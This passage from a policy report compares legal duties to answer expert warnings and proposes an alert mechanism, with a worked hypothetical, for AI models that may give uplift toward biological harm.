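| Coroner's report | The recipient, 56 days | Action with a timetable, or reasons for none | Public with redactions, plus a list of late organisations | 36 organisations on the first list | Reply with reasons by a deadline |
| WHO request to verify an outbreak | The government concerned, 24 hours | An initial reply and the available facts | Confidential at first | Depends on governments' candour | Slightly above acknowledging |
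| WHO temporary recommendation | Nobody, except a government that disrupts travel or trade, 48 hours | Any; stricter border measures need reasons | Public | Many governments have ignored the advice on travel | No duty, with one exception |

### What deadlines, publicity and penalties achieve

A deadline reliably produces a document, or at least a clear record that one is missing, but it doesn't ensure a remedy. On the railways, the remedy had to wait until Congress passed a law, and a hospital can answer a coroner on day 56 and change nothing. A reply is more likely to lead to action when the law also sets a date for the work, as it does at the nuclear sites, or requires an official to explain missed dates every year, as it does for airlines. Both rules still apply after the reply is sent, when most people have lost interest.

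The evidence that publicity works is encouraging but inconclusive. Companies with no duty to answer the NTSB often adopt its advice, and most recipients of coroners' reports seem to reply, although the worst consequence of not replying is being named on a list. But nobody has compared these systems with and without publicity. Organisations may answer coroners because the law requires it, and airlines have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Publicity also has less effect on recipients under stronger pressures, such as a health minister who closed a border in March 2020 and worried more about voters than about a request from the WHO.

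These systems can't show whether fines would help, because none of them fines recipients for failing to respond. They do show that a legislature can create a workable duty to respond without penalties. This matters when the recipient is a minister, because it is difficult to design a fine that a government would collect from itself.

Under the health regulations, governments accepted a 24-hour duty to share facts but insisted that the recommendations stay optional. Sharing facts constrains a government less than having to follow recommendations, at least in principle, and every country benefits from hearing about its neighbours' outbreaks. Governments would probably have the same preference in negotiations over international rules on AI and biology.

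### How much of this carries over to AI and biology

Transport investigators can establish from wreckage why a train left the rails, recommend a change, and see over the years whether similar accidents become rarer. Nobody could judge an advisory body on AI and biology by counting attacks, because there may never be one. But faults in AI systems are much more common than attacks, and experts can test for them repeatedly. If a developer promised to repair a filter by 1 June, an evaluator could try the same questions again on 2 June. A record of repaired faults could therefore help to judge the body, though it is a poorer measure than a falling death rate.

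Disputes about cause need not prevent a warning. The coroners' rules require only a concern that a danger could cause other deaths, not proof that it caused a particular one. A panel that suspected a model's safeguards were weak could meet a similar test without settling the argument about uplift. But the coroners' low threshold works because the consequence of meeting it is mild.

The rule against prescribing remedies would also suit a panel of biologists. They could tell a developer that its model gives too much help with a class of tasks, and leave the engineers to decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or restrict access. But a developer may prefer the cheapest change that satisfies the panel, whereas a coroner can usually trust a hospital to want fewer deaths.

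Several of these systems already publish selectively, so secrecy is more manageable than it seems in the usual debate over openness and safety. The Chief Coroner's policy on redaction is the most useful precedent. Before publication, officials usually remove information that could help someone cause a death, such as the name of a novel substance, the amount and how to obtain it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also tells coroners to leave such details out of the original report if the recipient can understand the concern without them. This reduces the information hazard at the start, when the fewest people have seen the document. It works less well when the dangerous detail is the entire warning.

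The ESRB's practice is better for those cases. It sends the complete warning to a few institutions besides the recipient and requires them to keep it secret. The nuclear board combines the two approaches by making its recommendation public and keeping the evidence classified. The board is probably the closest comparison for biology, because it too deals with rare catastrophes and information that could help an enemy.

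The comparison is weaker on the power to act on advice. The energy secretary's department owns the weapons sites, so a secretary who accepts the board's advice can have the work done. The health secretary's department does not own the AI models that NSABB might advise on. If a law required the secretary to answer NSABB within 90 days, the secretary might have to respond to advice about a commercial chatbot by saying that the department has no authority over the product. Even that reply would have some value. For example, a required answer to NSABB's 2016 advice on privately funded research would have put the need for legislation in writing at the time.

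The timing would need the most adjustment. Fifty-six or 90 days is reasonable for a hospital procedure or an aircraft part that will stay in use for years, but too slow for most advice about a leading AI model. The EU's two weeks for a decision on a qualified alert would be better. A developer or a ministry could confirm the basic facts within a day or two, as governments must when WHO asks about an outbreak, and then take a few weeks to decide on a remedy. WHO's three-month expiry would also suit advice about AI models, because a panel would have to test the current version before renewing a warning about an old one.

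## One warning followed through three systems

Suppose that on 1 March a university team finishes a small trial of a new chatbot. The chatbot is a closed general-purpose model that a large American company also sells in Europe. The team randomly assigned 40 beginners to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with either the chatbot or ordinary internet access. Fourteen of the 20 people with the chatbot succeeded, compared with five of the other 20. So wide a gap would rarely arise by chance, but nobody has repeated the trial, and the tasks only stand in for dangerous work.

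On the same day, an American university laboratory posts a biological AI tool for anyone to download. A specialist who tries it finds that it is unexpectedly good at a kind of design that could make a harmful agent more dangerous. By evening, 400 people have copies. The laboratory built the tool for research, with a federal grant and far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs.

Both cases are invented. In each of them the experts have a reasonable suspicion and no proof.

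### The chatbot

A member of the EU's scientific panel hears about the trial from the university team and starts drafting an alert that afternoon. She could first ask for the company's own test results, but she would need the support of 20 members, and would then have to wait up to two weeks for the AI Office and however long the company was given to answer, so she goes ahead without them. On 22 March, 33 of the panel's 60 members vote for the alert.

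The AI Office now has until 5 April to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information on 4 April, the alert no longer counts as complete and the deadline moves. The European Commission set no limit on how often the Office may make such requests.

If the Office acts, it can request documents and then test the model, but the European Commission's *Article 93* sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to ask for changes or a withdrawal. The company can instead make binding commitments. The Commission may then reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the company breaks those commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

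In the United States, CAISI may have tested the chatbot before its release and may already know what the trial found. The university team can write to CAISI, NSABB, a senator or the company, but none of them has to reply. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that the country has no comprehensive federal system for reporting incidents, reviewing models before release or stopping their deployment. California could penalise the company for breaking its published safety framework.

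The Biological Weapons Convention's science mechanism doesn't exist yet, so this example assumes that governments have created it roughly as drafted. An expert on the Reporting Committee reads about the trial in March. She has to wait for the next meeting, states must have approved the topic, and her colleagues must agree on a text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress in August on annual reporting, with periodic compilations for the Review Conferences. If that holds, governments could discuss the finding at their annual meeting, which CBW Events (2026) lists for 14 to 16 December this year. The report would probably describe a class of models without naming the chatbot.

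In this timeline, the dates of steps without a legal deadline are guesses.

| Date | European Union | United States | Convention, if the mechanism existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A panel member begins an alert. **No deadline** | The team writes to officials. **No deadline** | An expert reads about the trial. **No deadline** |
| 22 March | The panel votes and sends the alert. **No deadline** | CAISI may suggest changes to the company. **No deadline** | Nothing happens before the next meeting |
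| 5 April | The AI Office must decide, unless it has asked for more information. Two weeks | Nothing is due | Nothing is due |
| May | The company sends documents. The request sets the date | Nothing is due | Nothing is due |
| Summer | The Commission tests the model. **No deadline** | Nothing is due | The committee tries to agree on its annual report |
| December | The Commission may ask for measures. **No deadline** | Nothing is due | Governments discuss the report. **No deadline** for a reply |

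The company could act sooner than anyone in the table by tightening its filters on 1 March. The AI Office could also act before its deadline, since it may write to the company on the day the alert arrives, or without an alert.

### The design tool

The European panel probably can't send an alert about the design tool, because the tool isn't a general-purpose model. Anyone may report an alleged breach of the AI Act through the AI Office's Complaint Tool, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the laboratory probably has no duties under the Act, so there would be no breach to report. The panel could instead give ordinary advice, or send an alert about a chatbot that can operate the tool for a beginner.

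The subject suits the Convention's experts better, since a tool for designing biology is clearly relevant science. But by December the file would have been online for nine months. The laboratory's government could also object to the topic, perhaps out of a sincere wish to defend open research.

The American government has no alert to answer, but it funds the laboratory through a grant. Its July 2026 research policy doesn't cover the publication of a model, so the funder could not use it to order the file's removal. An official could still telephone the laboratory on 1 March and ask it to remove the file, and scientists who hope for another grant would probably take the request seriously. NIST could then check whether the screening software that DNA suppliers use would recognise the tool's designs. American officials therefore have more practical influence over the laboratory than over the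 company, while the European panel's power is useful only against the company.

| Case and system | Who learns of it first | Who may raise an alert | Who must answer | Earliest official action | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, EU | A panel member | The panel, by majority | The AI Office, without reasons | A request to the company on the day of the alert | Too few votes; repeated requests for information; closure; no measures |
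| Chatbot, US | CAISI, if it tested the model | Nobody | Nobody | Advice to the company the same day | Any official may ignore the letter; the company may refuse the advice |
| Chatbot, Convention | A committee member | Nobody, though the committee may report | Nobody | Discussion in December | Topic not approved; an expert objects; no government follows up |
| Design tool, EU | A panel member | Nobody, unless a chatbot can operate the tool | Nobody | An informal request to the laboratory | The legal definition of a general-purpose model |
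| Design tool, US | The funder, if somebody tells it | Nobody | Nobody | The funder asks for the file's removal the same day | The laboratory refuses, or people share their copies |
| Design tool, Convention | A committee member | Nobody, though the committee may report | Nobody | Discussion in December | The laboratory's government objects |

### A model alert clause

The clause below would suit a national panel or the EU's. It assumes that legislators also give the addressee the power to demand information from developers of biological tools, a power the AI Act does not provide.

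| Element | Proposed rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue it | The panel, on its own initiative, about any AI model, including one built for biological data. | The design tool escapes Article 90 because of its legal category, however dangerous it is. |
| Voting rule | A majority of votes cast, with at least half the members voting. To recommend restricting or withdrawing a model, two-thirds of votes cast. Dissenters may attach their reasons. | Absence no longer counts as opposition, no expert has a veto, and a costlier request needs wider support. |
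| Minimum evidence | Reason to suspect a serious biological risk, with at least one test or record that another expert can check. The panel states the model's version, the kind of user, its confidence and the response it wants. | An official can begin an inquiry on this basis before anyone has settled how much uplift the model gives. |
| Addressee | One named official who can demand information from developers. | Nobody feels obliged to answer a warning addressed to everybody. |
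| Days to reply | Two days to acknowledge the alert and 14 to reply with reasons. The official may ask for more information once, which adds at most seven days. | A single short extension stops an official from postponing the decision indefinitely. |
| Default action | If no reply comes, the panel's request for information goes to the developer in the official's name the next day, and the government's testing body starts its own tests. The official may cancel either step by giving reasons. | Silence then leads to an inquiry, and the official has to explain herself to stop it. |
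| Public summary | When the reply is due, the panel publishes the date of the alert, its general subject, the official's name and whether she replied. It withholds the model's name for as long as naming it would help misuse. | Journalists and legislators can ask about the reply without learning anything hazardous. |
| Confidential annex | Every voting member, the official and a parliamentary committee with security clearance may read the evidence. | In the EU only three panel members may read a company's documents, so most would vote without seeing them. |
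| Follow-up report | Within 90 days of the alert, the panel checks what the official promised, tests the current version, and renews or ends the alert. | The promised repair may not have worked, and the developer may have replaced the model. |
| Protection from dismissal | Members serve one four-year term. Only an independent tribunal may remove them, and only for listed misconduct. | Members have less to fear if the official they warn can neither dismiss them nor refuse to renew their terms. |

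For the chatbot, the clause is no faster than the EU's procedure. The official would still have to answer an alert of 22 March by 5 April, but she would have to give reasons, and if she didn't answer, the company would receive a request for its records on 6 April. The clause makes more difference to the design tool, because nobody can currently send an alert about it.

It would not work in Geneva without large changes. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that the chair based the mechanism's reporting powers on those of the chemical weapons board, but the biological treaty has no Director-General to reply. Nearly 190 governments would also be unlikely to agree by consensus to a default action that takes effect without their consent.

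### Unelected experts

The unelected panel would decide which models a minister must answer questions about. That gives it influence, because a minister who spends two weeks on one alert has less time for other dangers. The default action would give it more, since a company might have to hand over records without any elected person having decided that it should.

The best reply is that the official can stop the experts' request with a short letter. It takes effect only if she does nothing, under a rule the legislature wrote and can repeal. She may reject the finding or decide that another problem is more urgent, and the panel can't overrule her. In the United States, opponents might still argue that the default gives advisers a power that belongs to properly appointed officials. Sending the request in the official's name, and letting her cancel it, weakens that argument but might not defeat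 it in court.

Governments disagree about how much to leave to experts. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, surveyed the treaty's members for the UN's disarmament research institute. Of the 42 states that replied, 39 supported a systematic review of science, but 23 preferred a body with limited participation and 12 wanted some form of open participation. The replies are not a representative sample. Revill and colleagues conclude that states need to balance agreeing topics in advance with keeping the flexibility to deal with unexpected ones. The clause gives experts flexibility in which subjects they raise and leaves the choice of policy to the official.

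### Formulaic answers

An official who has 14 days to reply and is advised by a cautious lawyer may write that her department takes biosecurity very seriously and is in close contact with the developer. A short deadline may even encourage such answers, because it leaves her little time to find out more.

Legislators can make such a reply insufficient by listing what a reply must contain. The official should say whether she accepts the finding, what she will do and by when, and, if she refuses to act, which fact or competing priority decided the matter. "I need the company's test results before I can judge, and have asked for them by 20 April" would be an adequate answer on day 14. If the letter omits a required part, the panel should be able to treat it as no reply, which triggers the default action. The panel should judge only whether the parts are there and leave their quality to the parliamentary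 committee, because otherwise it could reject any answer it disliked.

A skilled lawyer could still satisfy the list while committing the department to very little. The follow-up test is a better safeguard than any rule about wording. If the official promises that the company will repair its filters, the panel can try the same questions again and publish whether the company did so.

### Timid experts and unasked questions

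A government that expects an alert to force it to act has good reason to prevent one. It can appoint people who dislike controversy, leave seats empty or define the panel's subject narrowly. This is the most serious objection to binding triggers, because the panel would be weakened before it could issue any alert, and outsiders would hardly notice.

This can begin early, as the Convention negotiations show. In one version of the text, the experts would report only on request, even though governments would have no duty to follow their advice. A government facing a stronger duty would presumably want even more control over the agenda. Revill and colleagues argue that such a mechanism can be credible only if its participants are free of political and commercial influence, but delegates have struggled to agree on how to ensure this.

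The European rules make quieter pressure on panel members possible. The European Commission appoints the members, decides whether to renew their two-year terms, and chooses the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence. These powers don't mean that officials would punish a member for an inconvenient alert, but a member who hoped for another term might worry about it, and nobody could easily prove why her term had not been renewed.

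The best defence is to limit what the clause makes binding. Silence leads only to a request for records and a test, so a government has much less to fear than if an alert automatically took a product off the market. Because the panel may act on its own initiative, ministers can't keep it quiet by not asking it questions. A legislature could also let scientific academies nominate some members and require the government to fill empty seats within 60 days. These protections would help, though a determined government could still find agreeable experts or cut the panel's budget.

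The objection is probably decisive against a trigger that would automatically restrict a model, because a government would choose members unlikely to use the trigger.

The Belfer Center proposes a different way around reluctant ministers, with licensed private auditors enforcing biosecurity safeguards to government standards. Auditors could act without waiting for a political decision. But if developers could choose their own auditor, strict auditors might lose business, which would make auditors reluctant to act too.

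### When the weights are already public

An alert about the design tool would arrive after 400 people had downloaded it, and nobody can recall their copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that even well-meaning users may accidentally weaken a released model's safeguards when they retrain it. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

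A government can act on an alert even if it can't recall the tool. It can ask the laboratory and the hosting site to take the tool down, which would make it harder to find. This won't stop anyone who already has a copy, and a public demand may prompt more people to look for one, so officials should ask quietly. They can also ask the laboratory to hold back the next version, which may matter more if the tool is improving quickly. Özcan and colleagues recommend deciding how openly to release each advanced model according to its demonstrated safety, and an alert about one version could provide evidence for that decision about the next.

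Other measures don't depend on controlling the software. RAND proposes nine safeguards, including wider screening of customers and of the materials needed for a weapon. Three others aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding rapidly to outbreaks. All four could still work after the software is released, but monitoring how people use AI models would not, at least for copies on private computers.

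Officials who have the confidential annex could ask DNA suppliers to check whether their software catches the tool's designs. The Belfer Center proposes extending screening to every private order above 50 nucleotides, creating a central system to detect when someone splits a suspicious order among several companies, and requiring licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. These measures would burden legitimate laboratories, and its report warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research.

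Public health agencies could improve the chances of catching an outbreak early by testing wastewater and air. Metagenomic sequencing is especially relevant because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratory staff don't have to know in advance which organism they are looking for. Agencies could also secure the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

Few of these systems can be ready two weeks after an alert, and RAND warns that several safeguards lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. An alert about public model weights is therefore most useful to a government that already has screening and surveillance in place and can direct them towards a new danger.

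An alert about a closed model can give officials some of the time they need to prepare. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about five to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may well be shorter now. If the result of the chatbot trial is right, officials should assume that a downloadable model will eventually give beginners similar help, and start improving DNA screening while one company can still switch the chatbot off.
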